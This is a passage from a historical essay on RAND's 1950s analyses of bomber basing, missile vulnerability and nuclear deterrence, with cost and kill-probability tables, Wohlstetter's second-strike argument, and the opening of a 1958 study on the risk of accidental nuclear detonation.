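Officers spent more than half of the time evaluating the warning and making decisions, so better radios could not solve this problem. The appendix therefore proposed a more automatic rule. If the number of unidentified aircraft in a region exceeded a fixed limit, the SAC bases there would evacuate without waiting for headquarters. The limit would be lower than the one for a national alert, because a false alarm at SAC would do much less harm than one that disrupted the whole country. The report suggested that SAC could set the limit so that its bombers evacuated two or three times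 a year, which would also give the crews practice.

The analysts insisted on separating evacuation from preparation for an attack. Under the existing plan, crews with enough time would load a month's equipment and deploy overseas. Flying the planes to a safe distance was faster. It was also safer, because a false alarm that sent bombers there to wait was much less serious than one that sent them toward the Soviet Union. Commanders could therefore order an evacuation on weaker evidence.

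SAC could also keep a minimum crew at exposed bases, move some wings inland and build taxiways for towing away planes that could not fly. These measures cost little compared with the bombers they might save.

### Thirty bombs, or a hundred and twenty

The analysts did not know how many bombs the Soviet Union would use against SAC in 1956. They noted that competent people disagreed by a factor of ten about the share of American bombers that Soviet air defenses would shoot down. Exact predictions were hopeless, so the analysts looked for differences between the base systems large enough that the ranking would hold despite the uncertainty.

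The table shows their estimates of the additional three-year cost of destroying the same industrial targets with B-47s. It excludes the value of equipment and bases that the Air Force already had.

| Base system | Low Soviet attack (30 bombs) | Moderate attack (120 bombs) | High attack (240 bombs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground refueling | $18.3 billion | $22.3 billion | $30.2 billion |
| Advanced overseas bases | $28.4 billion | $42.5 billion | $59.8 billion |
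| Air refueling | $36.0 billion | $41.8 billion | $59.6 billion |

Ground refueling was by far the cheapest option in every case. Advanced overseas bases were clearly cheaper than air refueling against 30 Soviet bombs, but cost about the same against 120. The Air Force could therefore choose ground refueling without knowing the size of the Soviet stockpile, though it needed some idea of the stockpile to rank the other two. The team also compared air and ground refueling for the B-36 and B-52, and air refueling cost at least 70 percent more for each.

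The summary's claim that Soviet attacks had relatively little effect on the ground-refueling system is somewhat misleading, because the system's cost rose by 65 percent between the lowest and highest levels of attack. The cost of air refueling rose by about the same proportion, while that of overseas bases more than doubled. The ranking stayed the same. The comparison in the last column is also a little unfair to the overseas bases, because the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union could strike them twice for each American strike. They reasonably argued that damaged bases would take longer to launch their bombers, but the assumption makes it hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the larger number of bombs.

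A rough calculation suggests that overseas bases would have cost more than ground refueling even without the risk of attack. In the low case, the overseas system needed 580 extra bombers to replace those destroyed on the ground, at an average cost of about $9.8 million each. Removing them would have saved about $5.7 billion. Ground refueling needed only 40 such bombers, so removing them would have saved about $0.4 billion. Overseas bases would still have cost nearly $5 billion more, largely because operating from them was expensive. The case for ground refueling therefore depended less on fear of a Soviet attack than the report's emphasis on vulnerability might suggest.

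In a separate test, the analysts examined how each system would perform if the Air Force misjudged the Soviet threat. They budgeted $40 billion for each system, designed it for a moderate threat, and then assumed that Soviet defenses and attacks were stronger or weaker than expected.

| Targets destroyed for $40 billion | Enemy weaker than expected | Enemy as expected | Enemy stronger than expected |
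|---|---|---|---|
| Ground refueling | 1,291 | 501 | 265 |
| Advanced overseas bases | 606 | 165 | 67 |
| Air refueling | 395 | 88 | 13 |

This test was harder because, in the earlier one, the planners had always bought the right number of bombers to replace their future losses. The ranking is the same in every column, although the results for ground refueling range from 265 targets to 1,291, too wide a range to predict the outcome of a war.

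An unexpectedly strong enemy reduced the results of the ground-refueling system by 47 percent, those of overseas bases by 59 percent, and those of air refueling by 85 percent. Air refueling lost the most because the number of tankers limited the size of each raid, and the planners had bought only as many tankers as they expected to need. The analysts admitted that they had made its results worse by requiring its bombers to attack every region at once. Attacking one region at a time would have helped, so the figure of 13 is probably too low.

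The team also considered that allies might withdraw permission to use their bases. If the United States lost all of its overseas refueling bases, the force designed for ground refueling could still destroy 206 targets, compared with 88 for the air-refueled force, but its bombers would have to fly one-way missions and try to reach a neutral country afterwards. The analysts did not recommend this as a normal way to fight. They proposed making some B-47s convertible into tankers as an inexpensive precaution.

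### What the tests left out

In the final campaigns, the analysts assumed that SAC's bases in the United States would have adequate warning and that SAC had improved its evacuation plan. Varying the number of Soviet bombs could not show what would happen if the warning failed, and the analysts' estimates for the American bases suggested that a failure would be disastrous. Evacuation made SAC less vulnerable to a larger Soviet stockpile but more dependent on having enough time.

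Wohlstetter and his colleagues expected evacuation to work against manned bombers through the 1950s, but warned that ballistic missiles might later arrive with practically no notice. SAC would then need another way to protect its aircraft, but they did not try to design one. Their ranking was robust for the bombers of 1956 to 1961, and they limited their claim to that case.

Most of the calculations also assumed that Soviet industry was the only target. SAC had other jobs, such as destroying Soviet bombers before they could attack and slowing an invasion of Western Europe. Bases close to the front would be useful for attacks that had to keep up with a moving army, and better for a conventional war like the one in Korea, where there was little danger of atomic attack. The analysts conceded these advantages but pointed out that the Air Force could turn refueling bases into operating bases if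 it needed to.

A defender of overseas bases could also argue that SAC should destroy the Soviet bombers first and then move its own aircraft forward. The team thought this unlikely to work, because the Soviet Union could protect its bombers in the same ways the team had recommended for SAC. The United States also knew much less about Soviet airfields than the Soviet Union knew about American ones. Its intelligence was fragmentary and relied partly on German photographs from the Second World War. In the team's simulated campaigns, SAC had destroyed most of its major industrial targets while much of the Soviet bomber force was still intact, so it would have little reason to move overseas by the time it was safe to do so.

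This argument is convincing if the Soviet Union strikes first, as the campaigns assumed, but less so if the United States strikes first, before the Soviets have evacuated their bombers. The analysts mentioned that American bombers might catch an unprepared enemy on the ground, but rightly thought it unsafe for a country that wanted to be able to retaliate to depend on this.

### How much did the Air Force change because of RAND?

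The team presented its results to the Air Force before publishing them, and the Air Staff reviewed them in 1953. In the report, Wohlstetter and colleagues call the plan to move all the medium bombers overseas the "formerly programmed" system. They describe the plan as it stood about a year earlier and say that the Air Force had moved away from relying solely on it since early 1954. By the time the report appeared, the Air Force was considering keeping some medium-bomber wings in the United States and sending them through overseas bases to refuel, much as RAND recommended.

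The timing is consistent with the study having influenced the Air Force but does not prove that it did. The report attributes the changes to the growing Soviet stock of nuclear weapons, a threat that Air Force planners could have recognized without RAND. It also says that the existing program had "many elements" of the preferred system and was moving closer to it. RAND may have said this partly to be diplomatic, since the Air Force was paying for the research, but the details support it. The Air Force already intended its heavy bombers to operate from home and stop at overseas bases on the way. It had also already chosen most of the overseas sites that RAND wanted to use for refueling, and it had an evacuation plan.

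The analysts showed that the Air Force's plan for using its heavy bombers was also better for its much larger force of medium bombers, and that the evacuation plan would fail at many bases unless SAC got more warning and made decisions faster. Together, these findings were a smaller contribution than inventing a new way to use bombers. A separate team under R. L. Belzer confirmed that the bases in the United States were vulnerable, so this part of the argument did not depend on a single set of calculations.

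Meilinger (2012), in *Bomber*, a history of SAC's early years, writes that SAC later acquired hundreds of tankers so that its bombers would not need vulnerable bases in Europe. On this account, SAC shared RAND's worry about overseas bases but preferred a solution that RAND had found far too expensive. This is evidence that the Air Force did not simply adopt the study's recommendations. It is weaker evidence against RAND's influence on how officers saw the problem, since they might have accepted the warning about the bases but disagreed about what to do.

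The number of tankers suggests that SAC had not abandoned ground refueling either, but combined it with air refueling. In a foreword to Meilinger's book, General John Shaud writes that SAC had about 2,000 bombers and 800 tankers when its commander, Curtis LeMay, left in 1957. RAND's purely air-refueled campaign had required 1,963 tankers for 1,599 bombers, even against the smallest Soviet attack. Its ground-refueled campaign had required 286 tankers for 1,270 bombers. The comparison is rough because aircraft changed during these years. Before RAND published its recommendations, the Air Force had already planned to have 720 KC-97 tankers in 1956.

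RAND has taken a favorable view of its own role. In *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, Vick and Ashby review 264 RAND reports on attacking and defending air bases, and they count the analysis of bomber basing among RAND's main contributions of the 1950s. They say that at critical moments RAND identified threats and possible solutions well before the wider defense community acknowledged them. This is not an independent assessment, because both are RAND researchers and did the work under an Air Force contract. But they also make a more modest claim, which the bomber-base study supports well, that RAND's greatest contribution was to provide systematic ways of comparing defenses. Officers already knew that an atomic bomb could destroy parked aircraft, but they had planned to spend billions of dollars on fighters and guns for bases where the bombers would probably not survive.

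## From bomber bases to a theory of deterrence, 1954 to 1961

The study of bomber bases had relied on evacuating SAC's aircraft before an attack arrived, but ballistic missiles would leave no time for that. In an internal working paper, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) considered what would happen if the Soviet Union acquired intercontinental missiles while SAC still depended on evacuation. Better radars near the bases might give SAC two and a half to three minutes of warning, which they wrote "would barely permit even prayer". They estimated that about 150 missiles would give the Soviet Union a 95 percent chance of destroying more than 80 percent of the bombers. Over the next few years, RAND's analysts developed this concern into a general argument that a country should judge its nuclear force by what would survive an attack.

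### How a shelter defeats an inaccurate missile

Wohlstetter and Hoffman proposed to exploit the weaknesses of early missiles, which would be inaccurate and carry fairly small warheads. They assumed a CEP of three nautical miles at long range, so half of the missiles would miss by more than that. Such misses would hardly matter against a bomber parked in the open, which a half-megaton bomb would wreck from 17,400 feet away, but they would matter a great deal if the bomber were in a strong underground shelter.

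The chance that one missile destroys a small target depends on R, the distance at which the bomb is lethal, and on the CEP:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

The formula assumes that misses scatter in a normal distribution, equally in every direction. The chance is 16 percent if R is half the CEP, 50 percent if R equals the CEP (by the definition of CEP), and 94 percent if R is twice the CEP. The table applies the formula to the lethal distances that Wohlstetter and Hoffman gave for a half-megaton bomb.

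| Protection for the bomber | Lethal distance | Chance that one missile destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,400 feet | 47% |
| Shelter that withstands 55 pounds per square inch of blast | 3,600 feet | 2.7% |
| Shelter that only the bomb's crater can destroy | 600 feet | 0.08% |

The moderate shelter cuts the lethal distance by a factor of about five and, because the formula squares the distance, cuts the chance of destruction by a factor of about 17. Building more bases has no comparable effect, as the base study had found. Wohlstetter and Hoffman tested a salvo of about 300 missiles against the medium bombers, with no missile failures. It destroyed 30 percent of them in the moderate shelters and about 2 percent in the toughest ones.

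Nobody knew what the toughest shelters would cost or whether engineers could build them. The analysts also warned that no shelter would stop an accurate bomber with a very large weapon. One 25-megaton bomb with a CEP of 1,500 feet would destroy an average of 33 of the 65 aircraft on their best-protected base. SAC would therefore have to shelter its aircraft from missiles and still be able to evacuate them when bombers approached. The analysts expected this defense to work until about the end of the 1960s, when missiles might become accurate enough to defeat it. In 1969, Wohlstetter would argue over the threat that accurate missiles posed to missile silos.

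### The attacks in R-290

RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (R-290, 1956), a staff report, considered the threats from bombers and missiles together. It rejected the usual way of comparing the U.S. and Soviet air forces, calling plane-for-plane matching "in the strict sense, irrelevant to the problem of deterrence".

The analysts also distrusted the government's war games, in which Soviet forces devastated the United States but SAC still struck back. The games' designers had usually fixed the amount of warning in advance and often sent the Soviet bombers straight at the strongest defenses. RAND's team included engineers, meteorologists and Air Force officers experienced in bomber operations. They worked out routes, winds, altitudes and navigation on maps, and looked for attacks a sensible Soviet planner would choose.

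| Year and attacking force | Method | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, 148 bombers | Fly at about 1,000 feet through gaps in the radar | 95% of the aircraft lost |
| 1956, 56 bombers | Arrive singly, at night, to look like ordinary air traffic | 86% of SAC's bombers damaged or destroyed |
| 1956, 300 bombers | Take fairly direct routes | 37% of the force evacuates, hardly any of it ready for combat |
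| 1961, 300 bombers | Fly around the end of the northern radar line | Slightly more than 30% of bombers survive if SAC is not on alert |
| 1961, 250 missiles | Arrive together, with little or no warning | About 70% of bombers and tankers damaged |

In the first attack, SAC's vital equipment and most of the stored bombs were at only 35 places in the United States. The Soviet planners sent three to eight bombers to each, so that one navigation error or breakdown would not spare a target. On average, the bombers spent about 30 minutes within radar cover before dropping their bombs, and many bases had practically no warning. Allowing for losses and failures, 102 bombs exploded over their targets. About two-thirds of the attackers were old TU-4s, which the West called Bulls. RAND assumed they would fly one way and most of their crews would escape to Mexico or to submarines.

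The United States planned to have 55 SAC bases by 1961, instead of 29, and a radar line across the far north. The Bear, a long-range Soviet turboprop bomber, could avoid that line by flying over the Pacific and approaching from the south. More than half the bases would then have less than an hour's warning. If a third of SAC's aircraft could take off within 15 minutes, nearly all of them would escape, but the attack would destroy almost all the rest.

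Counting surviving aircraft can also be misleading. In another calculation for 1961, 500 Soviet bombers flew straight through the northern radar line, giving SAC about four hours' notice. Most of SAC's aircraft survived, but only 12 percent took off ready for combat. The others lacked full crews, enough fuel or working bombing systems, and would have to prepare at airfields that a second Soviet wave was attacking. RAND therefore counted the Soviet targets that the remaining force could destroy.

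### Reconstructing the missile attack

RAND published enough of its assumptions for readers to roughly reconstruct the attack by 250 missiles. RAND itself used a more detailed method, dropping simulated bombs at random on the layouts of real bases.

Each missile carried a one-megaton warhead and had a CEP of five nautical miles. The warhead would damage an unsheltered bomber up to 26,000 feet (about 4.3 nautical miles) away, so the chance of damage was 1 − 0.5^((4.3/5)²), or about 40 percent, which matches RAND's figure. Rounding the distance up to 4.5 nautical miles would give 43 percent.

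Many missiles would fail to launch or would break down on the way. For a larger attack, RAND assumed that about 500 missiles would score four hits on each of 55 bases, so 220 missiles, or 44 percent, would arrive. At the same rate, 110 of 250 missiles would arrive, or two for each base. A bomber would have a 60 percent chance of escaping damage from one missile and a 36 percent chance of escaping damage from both, so the attack would damage about 64 percent of the bombers.

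This estimate is a little too favorable to the attacker, who cannot ensure that exactly two missiles reach every base. If the Soviet Union aims four or five missiles at each base, and each missile has an independent 44 percent chance of arriving, some bases will receive four hits and others none. The average damage then falls to 58 percent. RAND's figure of about 70 percent is higher, perhaps because its attackers aimed more missiles at the bases with the most aircraft.

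The next table repeats this last calculation with other values for accuracy and reliability.

| Bombers damaged by 250 missiles | 25% of missiles arrive | 44% arrive | 65% arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEP of 2 nautical miles | 71% | 91% | 99% |
| CEP of 5 nautical miles | 38% | 58% | 74% |
| CEP of 8 nautical miles | 19% | 31% | 43% |

RAND thought the CEP might be as low as two miles but would more likely be five or greater. With a CEP of eight miles and poor reliability, the attack would leave four-fifths of SAC undamaged. The conclusion that 250 missiles could cripple SAC therefore depended on how well a missile that the Soviet Union had not yet built would perform. RAND also claimed that fewer than 100 better missiles could destroy almost all of SAC. If only 44 percent of them arrived, fewer than 44 missiles would have to hit 55 bases, so the claim seems to require missiles that were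 more reliable as well as more accurate.

The case for shelters depends less on these unknowns. RAND estimated that the Soviet Union would need 16,800 of the same missiles to destroy 80 percent of a force in shelters that could withstand 200 pounds per square inch, 67 times as many as it would need against an unprotected force. The formula gives this ratio if shelters cut the lethal distance by a factor of about eight. A smaller CEP would reduce both missile counts, but the ratio between them would stay roughly the same.

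### Fifty measures for 5 percent of the budget

RAND recommended some fifty measures, which it divided into four groups:

- **Force the enemy to send a larger raid.** SAC would shelter its aircraft and store its bombs in more places, so that a raid small enough to escape notice could not do enough damage.
- **Get more warning.** The Air Force would fill gaps in the radar, extend it south through Mexico, and move SAC units inland. An automatic alarm would tell every base when a nuclear bomb exploded at any of them.
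- **React faster.** SAC would keep more crews and aircraft ready and begin to evacuate before it was certain of an attack.
- **Recover and strike back.** SAC would prepare hundreds of civil and military airfields where its scattered aircraft could land, refuel and receive orders.

The groups depended on one another. For example, a better radar network would be useless against a raid too small to recognize, and a fast evacuation would save many bombers, but they could not attack without somewhere to refuel.

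The program would cost $3.4 billion over six years, adding about 5 percent to the nearly $70 billion already planned for SAC and its defense. The government needed to commit only $60 million in the first year, mostly to start work that would take a long time. RAND argued that spending about 5 percent on protection was worthwhile at every budget it had studied, but it did not try to say how many bombers SAC should have.

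To support this, the analysts compared other ways of spending the same $3.4 billion. It would buy 90 more B-52s and 60 more tankers, but these would occupy only six more bases. If none of SAC's aircraft were on alert when Soviet missiles and bombers attacked together, the enlarged force could then destroy at most 8 percent of the Soviet cities on RAND's target list. The force with all four groups of measures could destroy 85 percent. Antiaircraft missiles bought with the money would work against bombers that flew at medium altitudes and used no decoys, but they would fail against better tactics and would not stop ballistic missiles.

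RAND also compared the cost of reaching a fixed level of retaliation under two sets of assumptions. In the harder case, the Soviet Union attacked with 500 missiles and 500 heavy bombers, and SAC had to destroy 85 percent of 270 urban targets. In the easier case, the Soviet Union attacked with 250 missiles and 300 bombers, its air defenses were half as effective, and SAC had to destroy 40 percent of the targets. The combined program was by far the cheapest in both cases.

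This was good evidence against relying on a single remedy, since most of the rival plans did that, but weaker evidence for these particular fifty measures. RAND conceded that the program did not depend on every detail. A better test would have removed the measures one at a time to see which were worth their cost. RAND reported one such comparison and found that, without the preparations for recovery, SAC could count on using only the bombers already on alert.

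### Why an unprotected force invites attack

The general public first met these arguments in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), which RAND issued in November 1958 and *Foreign Affairs* published in a shorter version the following January. The article attacked the common belief that nuclear war had become almost impossible because both sides had nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter argued that deterrence requires a force capable of a second strike, the kind of force his work on bases had tried to preserve.

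He listed six obstacles that a retaliatory force must overcome. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. A weapon that does well at one may do badly at another. For example, a submarine is hard to find but hard to send orders to, and a small missile is easy to hide but carries a smaller warhead.

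Wohlstetter used two journalists as examples of people who ignored the numbers or got them wrong. Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even in a shelter that could survive anything outside the crater, a bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving such an attack. With 1,000 missiles aimed at each bomber, that follows if each missile has only about a 1.5 percent chance of destroying its target. Joseph Alsop thought a surprise attack would be too difficult because the Soviet Union would have to hit 400 SAC bases in the NATO countries. Wohlstetter said Alsop had overstated the number of bases more than tenfold.

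Many optimists also assumed that the Soviet Union would attack in a way that suited the United States, over the Arctic and with plenty of warning. Wohlstetter called such imagined attacks "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies". He thought assuming them was especially misleading because an attacker chooses the time and method, and knows how many missiles he has even if the defender does not.

The most important part of his argument concerns the case where each side can destroy the other's forces by striking first. He compared this to a gun duel in a Western, where letting the other man draw is extremely risky. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had made the same point in 1954, writing that "a vulnerable SAC is an urgent invitation" and would make both sides trigger-happy.

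A simple model shows why. Suppose a leader in a crisis expects to lose 100 units if the other side strikes first, and nothing if neither side strikes. If he thinks the probability that the other side is about to attack is q, his expected loss from waiting is 100q. If he strikes first, he loses whatever the surviving enemy forces can inflict. When the enemy's force is unprotected and could inflict a loss of only 5, striking first has the smaller expected loss whenever q is above 5 percent. If protecting the force raises that loss to 80, q must be above 80 percent.

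The other leader faces the same choice, so each side's fear gives the other a reason to be afraid. When both forces are vulnerable, a small suspicion could start a war that neither side wants. Protecting both forces makes it safer to wait, which is why R-290 could describe protection of American forces as a source of stability while acknowledging that the Soviet Union could protect its own.

The model assumes that leaders would accept a loss of, say, 5 to avoid an even chance of losing 100. Wohlstetter defended this assumption by pointing out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. He thought its leaders might attack if the alternative looked worse, such as a disastrous defeat in a smaller war or a revolt spreading from Eastern Europe, but he did not expect them to attack whenever they could. This is a reasonable answer to the claim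 that no leader could ever choose nuclear war. But the model requires estimates of fear and of acceptable losses, which nobody could obtain from calculations about bombs and bases.

The article was an instant sensation, according to The Defense Post (2024), but its admirers drew different lessons from it. In February 1959, Air & Space Forces Magazine's commentary *The Delicate Balance of Terror* agreed that a deterrent should be judged by what would survive an attack, and concluded that American strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". R-290 had warned against expecting a larger force to make up for poor protection. But it also favored a large SAC because so little was known about Soviet plans, so the magazine had some basis for its reading.

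### What RAND contributed to the new defenses

By the early 1960s the United States was keeping some armed bombers in the air, sending others toward their targets on warning of an attack, and putting missiles in underground silos and submarines. The documents give much stronger evidence of RAND's role in some of these measures than in others, although writers often credit it with all of them.

The airborne alert was the measure RAND could least claim credit for. In 1956 RAND called it futile, because spending the entire $3.4 billion on it would raise the average share of SAC's aircraft in the air only from 4 to 9 percent. Two years later Wohlstetter still thought keeping a third of the bombers aloft would be extremely expensive. In *On the Value of Overseas Bases* (1960), a reply to an Air Force general, Wohlstetter credited the Air Force with recommending an airborne alert for the B-52.

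RAND has a stronger claim to the "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers fly to a set point and then turn back unless they receive an order to continue. R-290 described and recommended it in September 1956. In 1958 Wohlstetter wrote that SAC had recently adopted such a procedure and that the public had learned of it that May during a debate at the United Nations. RAND's recommendation clearly came before the public announcement, but SAC may already have been working on the same idea.

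The alternative was to send the bombers with orders to continue unless recalled. Suppose SAC launches 500 bombers on a false alarm and each has an independent 1 percent chance of missing a radio message. If the bombers need a message to turn back, about five will fly on to the Soviet Union, and the chance that all 500 will return is less than 1 percent. Under fail-safe, a bomber that misses a message turns back, so those five come home too. In a real attack, the same radio failures would reduce SAC's strike by only about 1 percent. Fail-safe therefore let SAC react to weak evidence of an attack at little risk. The base study had proposed separating evacuation from preparation for an attack for the same purpose.

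Unlike bombers, missiles could not be recalled, and a commander who wanted to fire them before the first explosions would have only minutes after a radar warning to decide. Wohlstetter estimated that radar would detect a Soviet land-based missile 13 to 16 minutes before it hit the United States, and that a submarine-launched missile would arrive in only about 10 minutes. He quoted General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor at SAC, who told Congress in 1959 that he would launch his alert bombers on such a warning without hesitation. Power would not launch the missiles, because the objects on the radar might be satellites or interference. The missile sites therefore had to be hardened so that the missiles could survive an attack.

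RAND made the case for hardening years before Power did. The 1954 paper found that shelters would protect missiles as well as bombers, and by 1956 RAND had engineers studying structures that could withstand 200 pounds per square inch. R-290 estimated that 24 Soviet missiles could destroy 80 percent of the 120 missiles the Air Force planned to deploy, if it left them unsheltered at three sites. These documents do not show that the Air Force acted because of RAND's advice. The Air Force also rejected the most expensive part of that advice and never built blast shelters for its bombers, which would have taken about half of the $3.4 billion.

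The Polaris submarines were the Navy's project, and RAND's 1956 program did not include them. In 1958 Wohlstetter acknowledged that they had "particular advantage" in surviving an attack, but he was wary of claims that they would make deterrence easy. RAND could use its methods to explain why the submarines were valuable, but it does not deserve credit for the decision to build them.

### The bombers and missiles that did not exist

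RAND's analysts said they had assumed Soviet forces no larger than those in American intelligence estimates, and usually considerably smaller. The estimates were far too high. At an air show in July 1955, Soviet pilots reportedly flew the same Bison jet bombers past the spectators more than once. American officials soon feared a "bomber gap" and predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred heavy bombers by the end of the decade. U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in July 1956, and the photographs showed far fewer bombers than expected. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen Bear and Bison bombers that year and still had fewer than 200 in 1961.

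This affects the attacks in R-290 to different degrees. The 1956 raid by 56 Bears and Bisons would have required nearly all of these aircraft that the Soviet Union had, and perhaps more. The raid by 148 bombers was closer to feasible because most of them were Bulls, which the Soviet Union had in large numbers. The Soviet Union could not have carried out the 1961 raid by 300 Bears.

RAND's estimate of the Soviet missile force was even less accurate. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. American satellites began returning photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. By September 1961, a National Intelligence Estimate put the number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers at only 10 to 25. The Soviet Union probably had fewer than ten, which put it behind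 the United States, and its crews needed many hours to prepare each missile.

With 25 missiles instead of 250, the reconstruction above gives damage to about 8 percent of SAC's bombers. RAND's sensitivity tests did not reveal the problem, because even the easier of its two cases assumed 250 missiles and 300 heavy bombers. The analysts' ranking held across the range they considered, but the true value for 1961 was far outside it. They wrote that they would not have proposed shelters for the bombers without a missile threat, so the Air Force lost little before 1961 by refusing to build them.

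The program as a whole may still have been the right choice, just as a homeowner whose house never burns down may have been right to buy insurance. Suppose SAC could spend the same money either on protecting its bombers or on buying 5 percent more of them. If the Soviet Union has a force capable of attacking the bases effectively, 80 percent of a protected bomber force survives an attack, but only 30 percent of an unprotected one. If it doesn't, all the bombers survive, and SAC has given up the extra 5 percent by buying protection. On average, protection leaves more bombers if the chance that the Soviet Union has such a force is at least about 10 percent. Given the intelligence available in 1956, a careful official could easily have thought the chance was higher than that.

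RAND correctly foresaw a growing Soviet missile threat but expected it several years too early. The Soviet Union had hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the second half of the 1960s. Wohlstetter's claim that the balance was delicate was much less accurate for the late 1950s than his claim that deterrence depends on what survives an attack, which would have been true whatever the number of Soviet missiles.

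### LeMay's plan to strike first

Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC until 1957, had a different answer to the danger of a surprise attack. That year Robert Sprague, an industrialist on a government panel on national defense, watched a practice alert in which no bomber took off in time. Sprague later recalled that LeMay was not worried. LeMay told him that American planes and listening posts would see the Soviet Union preparing its bombers, and SAC would destroy them on the ground. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied that it was his policy.

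RAND had already argued against such a plan in R-290. Preparations for an attack are ambiguous until the enemy does something irreversible, and the enemy may still call them off. Soviet leaders could also hide them by regularly holding large exercises. RAND wrote of the signs that intelligence officers would see, "We can state, unequivocally, that they will be equivocal." The analysts recalled that in November 1941 American officers had discounted a Japanese attack because it looked too dangerous for Japan. At the time, the Japanese were debating whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60, and they went ahead although most of them thought the odds were against it.

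RAND also objected that a decision to start a nuclear war would require long consultation in Washington, during which the Soviet Union might learn of it. In addition, a large SAC that could win only by striking first would give the Soviet Union a reason to attack before SAC did. Secret intelligence could not solve this problem, because a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it.

LeMay was probably more right about the late 1950s than RAND acknowledged. The Soviet Union had few long-range bombers, and preparing a large attack would have taken time and might well have attracted attention. But his plan required him to be right every time, since a mistaken warning would have led him to start a war. The plan would also have become less workable as the Soviet Union acquired missiles it could fire quickly. RAND's solution was better because SAC could misjudge a warning without losing its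 force or attacking by mistake.

### Blackett's objection

Patrick Blackett, who had advised Britain on hunting submarines during the Second World War, became one of Wohlstetter's sharpest critics. In the magazine *Encounter* in 1961, he charged that American strategists had mistaken Soviet capabilities for Soviet intentions. Wohlstetter's calculations described the best attack available to a Soviet planner willing to start a nuclear war, but they contained no evidence that such a planner existed.

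R-290 had anticipated part of this objection. It stated that its results did not imply that an attack was imminent, adding, "Nor do we think it is." It described an attack as "a matter of Soviet intention rather than Soviet capability", and its aim was to make attacking a bad choice in any crisis. In 1958 Wohlstetter added that the likelihood of war depends on the choices facing both sides, so asking whether the Soviet Union intends to attack makes little sense without specifying the circumstances. A government's intentions can change within days, but shelters and radar stations take years to build.

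These replies justify some insurance but do not show how much was needed. If planners consider only what an enemy could do, they can always imagine a larger attack, and so a need for more protection. Evidence about intentions could have helped them decide when to stop. Once the United States could count Soviet bombers and missiles, their small number suggested that Soviet leaders were not preparing to destroy SAC by surprise. This evidence was not conclusive, since Soviet leaders might have wanted a larger force but been unable to afford it or make it work.

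Wohlstetter treated the two sides differently in this respect. He warned that American missiles in Europe might suggest that the United States intended to attack, because they could be used to strike first but were too vulnerable to retaliate. He called this impression erroneous in the case of democracies but recognized that it could provoke a war. If Soviet leaders could misread American weapons, Americans could also misread Soviet ones.

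In 1958 Wohlstetter found a factual error in Blackett's *Atomic Weapons and East-West Relations* (1956). Blackett thought it safe to assume that no secret invention would upset his conclusions. A few pages later he doubted reports that American scientists had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. The reports were true, which invalidated his calculation of what such missiles could do to bomber bases. Wohlstetter took the case as a warning about analysis that relied on public information. But classified information could also mislead, since RAND's analysts had seen the secret estimates of Soviet forces and still assumed at least 25 times too many missiles for 1961.

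## Estimating the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, 1958

While Wohlstetter's group worked on protecting SAC's bombers from a deliberate attack, other RAND researchers studied how likely an American nuclear weapon was to explode by accident or be set off without orders. Fred Iklé, a sociologist, wrote the memorandum *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958) with Gerald Aronson, a psychiatrist, and Albert Madansky, a statistician. No such explosion had ever happened, so they could not estimate its frequency from past cases.

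A change in the weapons had made the question urgent. Crews kept the nuclear material of older bombs in a separate capsule and inserted it only when they might need it. Without the capsule, a crash could set off a bomb's conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In 1957 the United States began to deploy sealed-pit weapons, in which the nuclear material sat permanently inside the explosive. According to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a former engineer at the laboratory that designed the weapons' electrical systems, these weapons contained everything they needed to detonate even in storage. SAC had also begun to keep some bombers loaded and fueled around the clock.

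Accidents involving nuclear weapons were already happening. In January 1958 a B-47 caught fire at Sidi Slimane in Morocco, and the plutonium in its bomb melted into the runway, according to the National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013). In March another B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb on Mars Bluff, South Carolina. Its conventional explosive went off and injured six people, but the nuclear capsule was not in the bomb.

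### What a clean record can prove

Dividing the number of explosions by the number of operations gives a risk of zero. But a small risk and some luck would have produced the same record. Suppose that every operation, such as loading a bomb or moving it, has the same probability p of causing a nuclear explosion, and that the operations are independent. The chance of getting through n operations without an explosion is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5 percent chance:

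(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 operations without an explosion, the bound is 3/10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. The table shows how weakly this bound limits the risk over the next 100,000 operations.

| True risk per operation | Chance of no explosion in the first 10,000 | Chance of at least one in the next 100,000 |
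|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,300 | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 0.1% |

After 10,000 safe operations, an official could not tell whether an explosion in the next 100,000 was almost certain or very unlikely. Another 100,000 safe operations would lower the bound to 3/110,000, or about 1 in 37,000, but the country would have had to risk an explosion to get that evidence.

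The bound does not mean that p has a 95 percent chance of being lower. To make a statement of that kind, an analyst needs some opinion about p before looking at the record. Madansky used Bayesian reasoning, which makes that opinion explicit. The analyst gives each possible value of p a prior probability, multiplies it by the chance of the observed record if that value were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

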